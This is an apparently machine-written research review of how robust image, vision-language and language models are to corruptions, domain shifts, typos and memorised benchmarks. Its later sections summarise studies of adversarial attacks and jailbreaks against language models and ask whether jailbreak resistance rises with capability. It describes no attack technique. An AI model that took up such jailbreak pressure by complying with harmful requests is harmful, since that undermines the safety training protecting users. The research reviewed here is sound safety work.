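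variance between classes = average over classes of ‖ class average − overall average ‖²

Bao and colleagues measured how image vectors varied within and between classes on CIFAR-100, using clean images and images with each of the 15 standard corruptions at five severities. As severity increased, the vectors moved closer together both within and between classes, which they call variance collapse. Across the 76 settings, the variance between classes had a correlation of 0.98 with accuracy.

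They explain the collapse with a simplified model of an encoder and two classes. The encoder scales every image's vector to the same length, so anything it records about the corruption leaves less room for information about the object. With very many images, the variance between classes approaches

M / (M + I + s² × D + s² × N)

where M is the strength of the features that identify the class, I is the strength of irrelevant features such as the background, and s is the severity. D is the part of the corruption that is the same in every image, such as the general greyness of fog, and N is the random part. Suppose, with invented numbers, that M is 20, I is 60, D is 15 and N is 5. The variance is then 20/80 = 0.25 for clean images, 20/100 = 0.20 at severity 1, and 20/160 = 0.125 at severity 2.

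The collapse and the errors both increase with severity, so a correlation of 0.98 doesn't prove that the collapse causes the errors. Bao and colleagues provide better evidence with a method built on the idea that it does. As test images arrive, the method adjusts a few of the encoder's parameters to push the classes apart, using the model's own predictions as labels. This consistently raised accuracy on corrupted images. The result also complicates the argument for LAION-C, because familiar corruptions can still lower accuracy, and a test that uses them remains useful for measuring by how much.

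### Models that answer questions about images

Many current systems are vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and answer in words. They can often answer from general knowledge, so a high score on corrupted images may only mean that the model didn't need the image. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, allowed for this by also asking the questions with no image at all. They call the resulting drop in accuracy the visual gain, and express the damage from a corruption as a share of it:

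relative corruption error = (clean accuracy − corrupted accuracy) / (clean accuracy − accuracy without the image)

The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL answered 88.4% of questions correctly with clean images and 40.2% without images, so seeing the images added 48.2 points. The most damaging corruption lowered its accuracy by 26.3 points, or 55% of that gain.

The tests covered 11 models from four families, using multiple-choice questions and 49 ways of altering the image. Forty-two of the alterations came in three severities, and the other seven, such as turning the image upside down, had only one version, which makes 133 settings. The questions were 869 from MMBench, where images raised accuracy by an average of 46.7 points, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, a set of harder academic questions where images raised it by only 11.9 points.

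Changes to shape and position lowered accuracy far more than changes to brightness or colour. On MMBench, strong brightness reduction lowered average accuracy by 1.6 points, and turning the image grey lowered it by 3.2. Mild frosted glass blur lowered it by 8.1 points, and the worst setting, a resizing operation called "upsample", lowered it by up to 34. Saxena and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the models' image encoders, which work on small patches, are disrupted by anything that moves detail within or between patches.

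Some of the other large drops may come from the test rather than the models. Turning the image upside down lowered scores by 10.3 points, inverting its colours by 10.1 and mirroring it by 6.9, but the questions and the answers marked as correct stayed the same. If a question asks what is on the left or what colour a car is, the altered image may have a different correct answer.

### Whether harm grows with severity

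Saxena and colleagues call visual severity a weak predictor of difficulty. Mild glass blur lowered accuracy more than strong glass blur, and accuracy often did not fall steadily with severity for other corruptions either. These results support the claim better than their most striking comparison, between mild glass blur and strong dimming, which only shows that some corruptions are worse than others.

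On average, more severe corruption still did more harm. On MMBench, relative corruption error rose from 1.6% at the lowest severity level to 9.7% at the highest. Many of the exceptions may be due to chance, because the researchers counted one whenever a milder level did more harm than the next level up, even by a single question. They argue that sampling can't explain the exceptions because the corruptions are the same in every run, but a different set of 869 questions could have produced a different order.

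In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) report that mild corruption can raise accuracy while making answers less reliable. They tested 13 models on 849 questions with 19 corruptions at five severities. Averaged over all the corruptions, every model's accuracy fell, by 4.0 to 11.5 points, so any gains are limited to particular settings.

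The results show how accuracy can rise on corrupted images without better vision. Corruption turned 23% of correct answers wrong and 10% of wrong answers correct. At those rates, a model with 60% accuracy on clean images would lose about 10 percentage points, but one with 20% accuracy would gain about 3 because it has more wrong answers to change.

An answer can also become less secure without changing. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.8 on a clean image and 0.5 on a foggy one, with the rest spread over the other options. It scores the same on both, but is closer to a mistake on the second. To capture this, Sui and colleagues measure the gap between the model's confidence in its answer and 1 if the answer is right, or 0 if it is wrong. In the example, the gap grows from 0.2 to 0.5. If ΔC is the change in this gap and ΔS is the change in how evenly the model spreads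 its probability over the options, their score is

robustness alignment score = −ΔC − max(0, ΔC) × max(0, −ΔS) − max(0, ΔS) × max(0, −ΔC)

The second term penalises a model that becomes more decisive while its confidence becomes less justified. The third reduces the credit for an improvement if the model also becomes less decisive. In the example, both are zero and the score is −0.3. All 13 models had a negative average score. But Sui and colleagues chose the questions because three small models changed their answers under corruption, so these rates of change are probably higher than on ordinary questions. They present the test as a way to diagnose failures, not to estimate their frequency.

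### Parameter count and robustness

According to Saxena and colleagues, robustness isn't a function of parameter count. The table gives their MMBench results. A severe failure is a setting that lowers a model's accuracy by more than a tenth of its clean accuracy. The mCE here divides each model's errors by those of Gemma 3 instead of AlexNet's. The last column, calculated from their figures, makes the same comparison on clean images.

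| Model | Clean accuracy | Severe failures | mCE | Clean error, relative to Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 4 billion | 88.4% | 3.8% | 77.5% | 78.9% |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion | 90.2% | 5.3% | 70.8% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-VL, 30 billion | 90.7% | 3.8% | 62.9% | 63.3% |
| InternVL3.5, 4 billion | 86.3% | 9.8% | 98.3% | 93.2% |
| InternVL3.5, 8 billion | 89.1% | 8.3% | 81.2% | 74.1% |
| InternVL3.5, 14 billion | 86.6% | 9.0% | 92.0% | 91.2% |
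| Molmo2, 4 billion | 88.5% | 4.5% | 79.2% | 78.2% |
| Molmo2, 8 billion | 88.4% | 4.5% | 78.2% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 85.3% | 8.3% | 100% | 100% |

The smallest Qwen model had fewer severe failures than the largest InternVL model, so a model's family matters more here than its size. Within the Qwen family, mCE improves with size, but the last column shows that higher clean accuracy accounts for nearly all of the improvement.

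The range of sizes is narrow, however, and the largest Qwen model uses only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time. Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, compared two models further apart in size, with 500 million and 7 billion parameters. Erol blurred 100 images that both models had handled correctly, and each model lost 3 points. The larger model was running in a compressed form, and in a follow-up test Erol attributed 3 points of blur sensitivity to the compression. Each image is worth one point, so neither result is strong evidence about the effect of size.

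Newer models also have trouble identifying how an image has been distorted. *DistortBench* (2026) tested 18 vision-language models, including GPT-5.4, on this task. The best, a Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion parameters, scored 61.9%, compared with 25% for guessing. A version with 4 billion parameters scored 56.1%. Identifying a distortion is a different skill from naming the object in the image, so these scores don't show how well the models would do on LAION-C.

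### Reasoning models and distractions

Some vision-language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compared six such models with the ordinary models they were built from. Of the questions that both models in a pair answered correctly on clean images, an average of 91% were still either both right or both wrong after the images were corrupted with noise, blur and similar damage. Reasoning seems to add little protection against a damaged image, probably because the model still depends on the same view of the image.

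The researchers then used an image generator to add true but irrelevant information, such as extra text or objects, to 506 clear images without changing the correct answer. People checked every edit.

| Model | Clean images | With distractions | Drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 80.0% | 73.7% | 6.3 |
| Five reasoning models built on it | 71.9% to 83.4% | 61.3% to 75.3% | 8.1 to 12.8 |
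| Qwen3-VL | 84.8% | 83.6% | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-VL, reasoning version | 85.0% | 81.0% | 4.0 |
| GPT-4o | 76.7% | 69.2% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5 | 81.6% | 78.1% | 3.6 |

All six reasoning models lost more accuracy than their originals. But one of them, MMR1, still scored higher on the distracting images than Qwen2.5-VL, 75.3% to 73.7%, because it started from a higher score. Some of the differences are small. The two Qwen3-VL drops differ by about 14 questions.

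GPT-5 mentioned the added information in 53% of its wrong answers and 9% of its right ones. This fits Sun and colleagues' explanation that distractions cause errors because models treat the irrelevant detail as evidence in their reasoning, although a model might also mention more details when a question is already hard for it.

### Whether an artificial test says anything about use

LAION-C includes distortions that no camera produces, such as turning a picture of a dog into a mosaic of other photographs. Li and colleagues accept this lack of realism because they want to test models on unfamiliar damage, and a web-trained model has probably seen every realistic kind. They describe LAION-C as a stand-in for challenges that nobody has foreseen. This aim is reasonable because a deployed model will eventually receive images that its developers didn't plan for.

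Resistance to one artificial distortion may not carry over to another. GPT-4o beat Gemini 1.5 Pro by 19 points on Glitched but lost to it by 7 on Geometric Shapes. If the order of two models depends this much on the distortion tested, an average over six distortions doesn't reliably predict how the models would handle a seventh. Similarly, the earlier comparisons with real photographs found that training on corruptions helped mainly when the real images differed in texture or fine detail.

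A useful next step would be to test whether LAION-C scores predict accuracy on natural test sets after controlling for standard accuracy, as Taori and colleagues did for the older corruptions. The natural images would have to be unfamiliar to the models too, and that is hard to guarantee when a model has been trained on much of the web. Until then, LAION-C is better evidence of whether models can generalise at all than of which model will make fewer mistakes in use.

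Whether a model has trained on a kind of damage matters much less when that damage is known to occur in use. If a camera's software resizes every picture, the large losses from resizing in VLM-RobustBench are a practical warning, whether or not the models had trained on resized images. But the tests apply only one kind of damage at a time. A photograph taken from a moving car at night may be dark, blurred, noisy and compressed at once, and Sui and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't cover such mixtures.

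## The same questions asked of language models

A language model can also face text unlike its training data, such as a new subject, an informal style or a misspelled question. In 2020 some of the Berkeley researchers behind the image test sets studied whether size and pretraining help in such cases. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, compared 13 models on seven datasets. All the shifts were natural. The researchers either split a dataset by its source or subject, or trained on one dataset and tested on a similar one:

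- SST-2 contains short film reviews by experts, and IMDb contains long ones by ordinary viewers. Models trained on one set and then judged whether reviews in the other were positive.
- The Yelp set contains restaurant reviews, split into American, Chinese, Italian and Japanese food.
- The Amazon set contains product reviews, split into five kinds of clothing plus music and films. Models predicted the number of stars.
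- STS-B contains pairs of sentences that people rated for similarity. Two of its sources are news text and two are captions.
- ReCoRD contains comprehension questions about news articles, split into CNN and the Daily Mail.
- MNLI tests whether one sentence follows from another. Models trained on telephone conversations, then faced letters and face-to-face conversations.

The simplest model, a bag of words, ignores word order. An LSTM reads the words in order and keeps a running summary of them. The LSTMs here started from word2vec or GloVe, which assign each word a fixed list of numbers. BERT is a transformer that Google pretrained to fill in missing words, and RoBERTa is a similar model pretrained on more text. The researchers fine-tuned the pretrained models on each task.

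The table gives each model's score on text like its training data, followed by its score on shifted text. The caption and headline rows show the correlation between the model's similarity ratings and people's, multiplied by 100. The other rows show the percentage of correct answers.

| Training text, then shifted text | Bag of words | LSTM with word2vec | BERT Base | BERT Large | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
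| Expert film reviews, then viewers' reviews | 80.6, 73.9 | 87.5, 78.0 | 91.9, 87.5 | 93.6, 88.3 | 95.6, 92.8 |
| Viewers' film reviews, then expert reviews | 85.9, 78.3 | 89.9, 63.7 | 91.8, 87.6 | 92.9, 88.6 | 94.3, 91.0 |
| Image captions, then video captions | 39.7, 4.4 | 75.7, 38.3 | 91.8, 89.5 | 92.8, 90.5 | 94.2, 94.3 |
| Headlines, then other news sentences | 26.8, 10.1 | 66.2, −1.9 | 87.0, 69.9 | 88.3, 63.6 | 91.3, 75.5 |
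| American restaurants, then Chinese ones | 87.2, 82.4 | 88.0, 87.2 | 90.8, 91.0 | 91.0, 90.6 | 93.0, 90.8 |
| CNN articles, then Daily Mail articles | – | – | 53.2, 46.7 | 67.2, 59.8 | 71.5, 72.2 |

The pretrained transformers' scores usually fell much less than the older models' scores. When the test moved from viewers' film reviews to experts' reviews, the LSTM's score fell 26 points and RoBERTa's fell 3. On headlines, the LSTM's ratings were unrelated to people's. Some shifts, such as between reviews of Chinese and American food, barely affected any of the models, probably because people praise both in much the same words. BERT did struggle with very large changes of subject, such as from baby clothing to music.

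Pretraining also helped models detect unfamiliar text. Hendrycks and colleagues gave film-review classifiers text from other sources and treated low confidence as a sign that the text was unfamiliar. They set the threshold to catch 95% of the text from other sources, then counted how many ordinary reviews it flagged by mistake. Random guessing would flag 95%. The word2vec LSTM flagged 92% on average, BERT Large 31% and RoBERTa 43%. RoBERTa was better than BERT at classifying shifted text but worse at detecting text from other sources.

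### Size, distillation and varied data

BERT Large has about three times as many parameters as BERT Base, but in the table it lost about as much accuracy under shift or more. On headlines it lost 25 points, while BERT Base lost 17. Hendrycks and colleagues also found no benefit from size in ALBERT, a related model, whereas in computer vision larger networks had lost less accuracy under shift. BERT Large was still more accurate than BERT Base on shifted text in four of the six rows.

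The paper also reports that distillation can reduce robustness. After training on CNN, DistilBERT, a small model that learned to imitate BERT, scored 10.2 points lower on Daily Mail questions than on CNN questions, compared with a drop of 6.6 for BERT Base. But the Daily Mail questions seem to be harder for all the models, as the paper acknowledges. Even most models trained on the Daily Mail did better on CNN. A fairer comparison keeps the test fixed and changes the training data. On Daily Mail questions, DistilBERT scored 34.8% after training on CNN and 36.7% after training on the Daily Mail, a difference of 1.9 points. The difference for BERT Base was 1.5 points, so most of DistilBERT's apparent fragility on this dataset disappears. DistilBERT lost slightly more than BERT Base on MNLI and was about as steady on restaurant reviews, so the evidence that distillation reduces robustness is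 weak.

The main result holds under the same check. On video captions, the LSTM scored 38.3 after training on image captions and 85.9 after training on video captions, while RoBERTa scored 94.3 and 94.9.

Hendrycks and colleagues credit RoBERTa's advantage over BERT Large partly to its larger and more varied pretraining data, which they call one of the largest differences between the two models. Quantity can't be the whole explanation, because GloVe was trained on about 840 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and BERT on only about 3 billion. But BERT learns how words work together in a sentence, while GloVe gives each word the same numbers wherever it appears.

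### Wrong labels in the training data

Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022), in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, trained many of the same models on SST-2 and IMDb reviews after reversing between 30% and 90% of the positive and negative labels. They did not change the test reviews. They conclude that pretrained transformers are less robust to noisy data than older models.

This conclusion depends heavily on the measure, which divides the change in the share of wrong labels by the change in accuracy. With 30% of the labels reversed, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 88.7%, while that of a simple model that adds up word2vec vectors fell from 80.8% to 80.5%. The ratio is about 5 for RoBERTa and 130 for the simple model, although RoBERTa was 8 points more accurate. The measure also includes training sets with half the labels reversed, from which no model can learn to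 choose between two classes. Every model then scores about 50%, so the models that were most accurate with correct labels necessarily fall furthest.

Some of the results count against the transformers. BERT Base's accuracy fell by 11 points to 80.4%, below both LSTMs, which had started about 5 points behind it. (The paper's summary table gives 80.4% for the transformers as a group, but the appendix shows that this is BERT Base's score alone.) BERT Large and RoBERTa, though, remained the most accurate of the ten models. Mishra and colleagues also tried to find the mislabelled reviews by building simple classifiers on RoBERTa's internal representations and looking for the examples they got wrong, but this method removed correct and incorrect labels in roughly equal proportion.

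In the earlier experiments with tiny images, pretraining greatly reduced the damage from wrong labels. The two results are hard to compare because the measures differ, and neither shows how a model trained on correct labels handles unfamiliar text or images.

### Does the accuracy line hold for text?

For image classifiers, standard accuracy usually predicts shifted accuracy along a nearly straight line. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, looked for such a line using SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. A model answers by marking a stretch of words in the paragraph. The usual score, F1, gives partial credit for overlapping words:

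F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the model's words that belong to the correct answer, and recall is the share of the correct answer's words that the model included. If the correct answer is "Robert F. Kennedy" and the model marks only "Kennedy", precision is 1, recall is 1/3 and F1 is 0.5.

The researchers repeated SQuAD's original procedure on new Wikipedia paragraphs, New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews. All four sets used the same pool of online workers, with almost the same instructions and pay, so they differed mainly in the source of the text. The researchers tested over 100 models from SQuAD's public ranking. To compare the models with humans, they also answered about 1,000 questions per set themselves, after 500 practice questions.

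| New test set | Average drop for models, in F1 points | Drop for people | Slope of the line | r-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| New York Times | 3.8 | 0.1 | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 | 1.19 | 0.90 |
| Amazon | 17.4 | 3.0 | 1.36 | 0.89 |

The linear fit was good, and on Amazon reviews it improved to 0.94 on the probit scale. As with ImageNetV2, the best models kept their lead on the new Wikipedia questions, so there was no sign that years of tuning against the old test had caused overfitting. Better models also lost less on Amazon reviews. BiDAF, an old model, fell by 21 points there, while XLNet-123, one of the best, fell by 9.

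People were far above the line. They and the top model, XLNet, scored 95.1 on the original test, but on Amazon reviews people scored 92.1 and XLNet scored 81.7. XLNet was an exception on news articles, where it lost nearly 10 points while closely related models did much better. Miller and colleagues found that differences between the original and new questions in answer type, grammar and reasoning explained little of the drop.

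They then tested models that other researchers had trained on six question-answering datasets at once. The best of these, Delphi, was well above the line on Reddit and Amazon, but many others were on or close to it. Extra training data helped only some models, much as it had with images.

### Fine-tuned models and models that only read a prompt

*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) extended the comparison to more than 350 models and 15 shifted datasets, including medical articles, film plots and English exams. The models had between 11 million and 175 billion parameters. SQuAD was again the standard test, and the baseline came from models fine-tuned on all of its training questions.

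Among the fine-tuned models, changing the architecture, adjusting only a few parameters, or using either of two training methods designed to improve robustness made no difference to effective robustness. Within the BERT and GPT-2 families, model size wasn't strongly correlated with it. These results closely match those of Taori and colleagues for images.

The exceptions were also similar to those among image models. Models that answered without any training on SQuAD, either from the question and passage alone (zero-shot) or after reading a few solved examples in the prompt (in-context learning), were well above the baseline. The best fine-tuned model beat the best in-context model by more than 10 points on SQuAD, but the two scored about the same on the other datasets. When Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned large GPT models on 16 to 1,024 SQuAD questions, effective robustness fell as the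 number of questions rose, much as CLIP's advantage had shrunk with more ImageNet examples.

Part of the advantage may come from the choice of baseline, as Shi and colleagues found for image models trained on different data. A model fine-tuned on SQuAD learns habits specific to that dataset, such as the typical length of the answers annotators marked, and a model without this training loses points on SQuAD for reasons unrelated to understanding. On SearchQA, which contains quiz-show questions, only the largest prompted models kept the advantage.

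### Pretraining data sets the trend

Newer language models rarely have a standard test that matches their training data, so researchers have looked for similar trends in a model's loss. The loss on a piece of text is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives it, so a lower loss means that the model found the text less surprising. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, compared loss on general web text with loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions, using over 6,000 saved versions of models. They named the image studies as their inspiration. The two losses follow a curve:

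test loss ≈ K × (web-text loss − E₁)^κ + E₂

E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses that models trained on this data can reach on the two kinds of text, K sets the steepness of the curve, and κ sets its bend. With invented values of K = 1.2, κ = 0.9, E₁ = 2 and E₂ = 0.5, reducing a model's web-text loss from 3 to 2.5 reduces its test loss from 1.7 to about 1.14.

The researchers changed one part of the training at a time and checked whether the new models followed the same curve. Changing the pretraining data moved the curve substantially. Model size, context length and optimizer settings had little or no effect on it, and even replacing a transformer with Mamba, a very different architecture, barely moved it. A larger model trained on the same data therefore does better on both web text and the benchmark, but its benchmark improvement is about what its web-text loss predicts.

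This result strongly supports the view that data matters more than design, and it agrees with the CLIP experiments. But it is limited as evidence about robustness. The models Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained had only about 420 million parameters, though they also used larger published ones. The benchmarks differ from web text in task as well as style. Two models with the same loss on correct answers can also differ in how often they pick the right option.

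### Misspelled and reworded questions

Typing errors are the nearest text equivalent of the image corruptions in ImageNet-C, because software can add them to any question at a chosen rate. They can disrupt language models because the models process text in chunks of several letters, and one wrong letter may split a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces.

Most recent results show modest losses. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) altered French questions in several ways and found that keyboard errors did the most harm at the strong setting, lowering the accuracy of six models by 0.89 to 4.02 percentage points. The larger models in each family lost less accuracy, but size didn't bring the same benefit to calibration. Calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, rose in 9 of 12 combinations of model and strength. A model can therefore keep giving the right answers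 while its confidence becomes less reliable.

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) found a clearer effect of size across several languages. At a typo rate of 10%, the small Gemma models lost 9.9% of their score and the large ones lost 3.7%. Instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, raised scores but didn't seem to make models more resistant to typos.

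*LANTERN* (2026) reports no clear correlation between size and robustness. The models it discusses have roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters, a narrow range in which differences in training could easily hide an effect of size. Some models improved slightly on altered questions. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, typing errors had no consistent effect. Small models probably guess at many of these questions, and typing errors don't make guesses less accurate.

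The studies suggest that larger current models handle spelling errors somewhat better. The finding about BERT involved changes of source and subject, so it doesn't conflict with this. A relative drop can shrink simply because a model is better at the task, so the studies don't establish that size brings effective robustness. Misspelled text is also common on the web, so these tests, like ImageNet-C for web-trained image models, may use a kind of damage that was already common in the models' training data.

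Paraphrasing a question changes its wording without adding spelling errors. According to *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), most models scored lower on paraphrased benchmark questions than on the originals, on every benchmark tested.

### Memorised questions and contaminated images

A possible reason for the drop on paraphrases is that models have seen the original questions in training. Benchmarks circulate on the web for years, often with their answers. If memorization raises the original scores, older benchmarks should be affected more, because they have had longer to spread. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* found that more models tended to do better on the original wording when the benchmark was older, but the correlation with release date (−0.33) wasn't statistically significant.

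Paraphrasing is also an imperfect test for memorisation. A model that has memorised an answer may still give it when the question is reworded, which would hide the memorisation. An automatic paraphrase may also be less clear than the original, which would lower scores even if the model had memorised nothing. Writing new questions by the original procedure, as Miller and colleagues did for SQuAD, avoids both problems. Their reassuring result concerns models from 2020 and earlier, which were trained on far less of the web than current models, so it can't be assumed to hold for current ones.

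Copies of test items in the training data are a bigger worry for text benchmarks than for image benchmarks. CLIP's scores on ImageNet-R depended much more on having seen renditions in training than on having seen close copies of the test pictures. A web page that reproduces a text benchmark question may also give the correct answer, whereas the caption on a copy of an ImageNet-R picture may not name the object.

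Training on the same kind of data as a test and training on the test questions themselves both inflate a score. A model that has learned from many cartoons can recognise new ones, whereas a model that has memorised the answer to one exam question has gained almost nothing it can use elsewhere. Replacing the test items solves the memorisation problem, but a model trained on cartoons would still have an advantage on new cartoons.

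### Worst-case inputs

Tests with spelling errors and changes of subject measure a language model's average robustness. Robustness to deliberate attacks follows different trends, as it also does in image classifiers.

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) studied how a language model's size affects its resistance to attack. They tested models from two families, Pythia and Qwen2.5, with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. Most of the tests were classification tasks, such as recognising spam or judging film reviews. They counted an attack as successful only if it turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

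Without special training, larger models were often, but not always, more resistant to attacks. The largest Pythia model resisted attacks on film reviews far better than the smallest. On spam, however, one Pythia model was easier to attack than another with a fiftieth of its parameters, and on a task that compares the lengths of words, size didn't help at all. For models of every size, attacks succeeded steadily more often as attackers used more computing power.

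Adversarial training helped much more than model size. The researchers repeatedly attacked each model and trained it on the results, and after five rounds the attacks' success rate on several tasks had fallen from over 90% to under 20%. Larger models needed fewer training examples to reach a given level of protection, but more computing power, because they use more of it on each example. They also kept more of their protection when the attack changed slightly, but no model was well protected when it changed a lot.

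Howe and colleagues then compared the computing power needed by attackers and defenders. At every model size they tested, when the defender doubled the computing power used for adversarial training, the attacker could keep up by less than doubling their own. For example, if the attacker needed 1.7 times as much for each doubling by the defender, then after five doublings the defender would be using 32 times as much as at the start and the attacker only about 14 times as much. But each increase in model size also raised the computing power needed for an attack. If this trend continued, sufficiently large models with adversarial training could eventually take more computing power to attack than to defend. Howe and colleagues present this as conditional, and it is extrapolated from one kind of defence and from models much smaller than today's leading ones.

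On one task, which tested whether models would refuse harmful requests, each larger Qwen2.5 model resisted attacks better than the smaller ones. These models had received safety training, and Howe and colleagues think the larger ones learned more from it. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which compared Qwen2.5 models of three sizes, likewise found that the benefits of scale vary between types of attack.

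### Safetywashing

These results suggest that some kinds of robustness improve as models become more capable and others don't. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how closely scores on a wide range of AI safety benchmarks rise with general capability. The title refers to presenting general improvements in capability as progress on safety. Two of the researchers, Steven Basart and Dan Hendrycks, had helped create ImageNet-A.

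They first gave each language model a capability score:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and similar skills.
2. They rescaled each benchmark to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that no benchmark dominated because of its units.
3. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of benchmarks along which the models differ most. This single sum accounts for about 71% of the variation in all the scores.
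4. Each model's capability score is its value on that sum.

If there were only two benchmarks, each weighted 0.71, a model one standard deviation above average on both would score 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.42. The actual scores ranged from −7.56 for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to 4.85 for a large Mixtral model.

They then calculated the Spearman correlation between the models' capability scores and their results on each safety benchmark. This correlation compares only the order of the models, and equals 100% if the two orders are identical. They reversed some scales so that a higher score always means safer behaviour. For image models, they used ImageNet accuracy as the capability score.

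They treat correlations below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. The table gives the results for robustness and each test's correlation with the computing power used in training.

| Test | What it contains | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI | reasoning questions that people wrote to fool earlier models | 81.5% | 86.1% |
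| AdvGLUE | language tasks with typos, paraphrases and other changes | 65.5% | 69.2% |
| AdvGLUE++ | language tasks with stronger changes to words | 45.8% | 48.5% |
| Three sets of jailbreaks | attempts to make a model answer harmful requests | −42.8% to −28.4% | −22.5% to −9.2% |
| ImageNet-A | photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong | 97.9% | – |
| Attacked ImageNet images | tiny changes calculated to mislead each model | −41.8% | – |

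The first three tests and ImageNet-A consist of fixed examples, most of them chosen because particular older models got them wrong. Newer models' scores on these tests rise largely with their general ability. AdvGLUE's changes to its tasks seem to add little, since scores on the ordinary versions had a 61.7% correlation with capability. Resistance to jailbreaks and to calculated image attacks didn't improve with capability, and if anything got slightly worse.

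Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety benchmarks they studied measured mostly general ability. They conclude that ordinary development will probably deliver any safety property that improves whenever models become more capable, so safety researchers should work on the problems that will remain. They recommend that researchers report how strongly each new safety benchmark correlates with capability, and that developers advertise a gain as safety progress only if it exceeds what general improvement would bring.

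Ren and colleagues add that early research on corruption robustness proposed measures that control for capability, but that later work moved away from them. Relative mCE fits this description, since researchers reported it much less often than plain mCE. They therefore doubt that asking people to use such measures responsibly is enough, and prefer benchmarks that control for capability by design.

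### How far the argument goes

Ren and colleagues, like Taori and colleagues, wanted to keep general accuracy from being mistaken for robustness, but the two groups use a high correlation differently. Ren and colleagues treat it as a reason to distrust a benchmark. Effective robustness requires it, because only a close fit gives a reliable baseline from which a model can stand out. A test like ImageNetV2 would look redundant by the first standard, yet researchers used it to show that some methods perform a little better than their accuracy predicts. A model's distance from the fitted line can still be informative even though its raw score on such a test is a poor measure of safety progress.

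A correlation also describes only the models in the sample. According to the paper, the image results on adversarial robustness come from 63 networks with adversarial training. The correlation can fail to hold outside such a group. For example, zero-shot CLIP did far better on ImageNet-A than a ResNet-101 with the same ImageNet accuracy. Ren and colleagues could reply that CLIP's varied training data is a general improvement, which would support their broader point that ordinary progress is enough to raise scores on such tests. ImageNet accuracy would still be an incomplete measure of an image model's capability.

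The language results come from at most 26 models, so the weaker correlations are imprecise. A correlation of −31% in a sample of that size is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −63% to +8%. The data show no clear rise in jailbreak resistance as capability increases, but they don't show that it falls either.

The negative correlations may also arise because companies differ in how much they train their models to refuse harmful requests. A very capable model released with little refusal training lowers the correlation. Within the Qwen2.5 family, where training differed less, Howe and colleagues found that larger models refused more reliably under attack. A low correlation across companies therefore doesn't rule out a benefit from size when safety training is the same.

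The advice to leave correlated problems to ordinary progress is about how safety researchers should spend their time, and it assumes that users can wait for better models. A hospital or carmaker already using a model needs it to handle unfamiliar inputs now, and may not be able to run a larger one. Ren and colleagues mention a related argument, that self-driving cars remain uncommon because they aren't robust enough, but they cite it as a reason to regard robustness as a capability. On that view, robustness work is still worth doing, and the dispute is mainly over whether to call it safety research.
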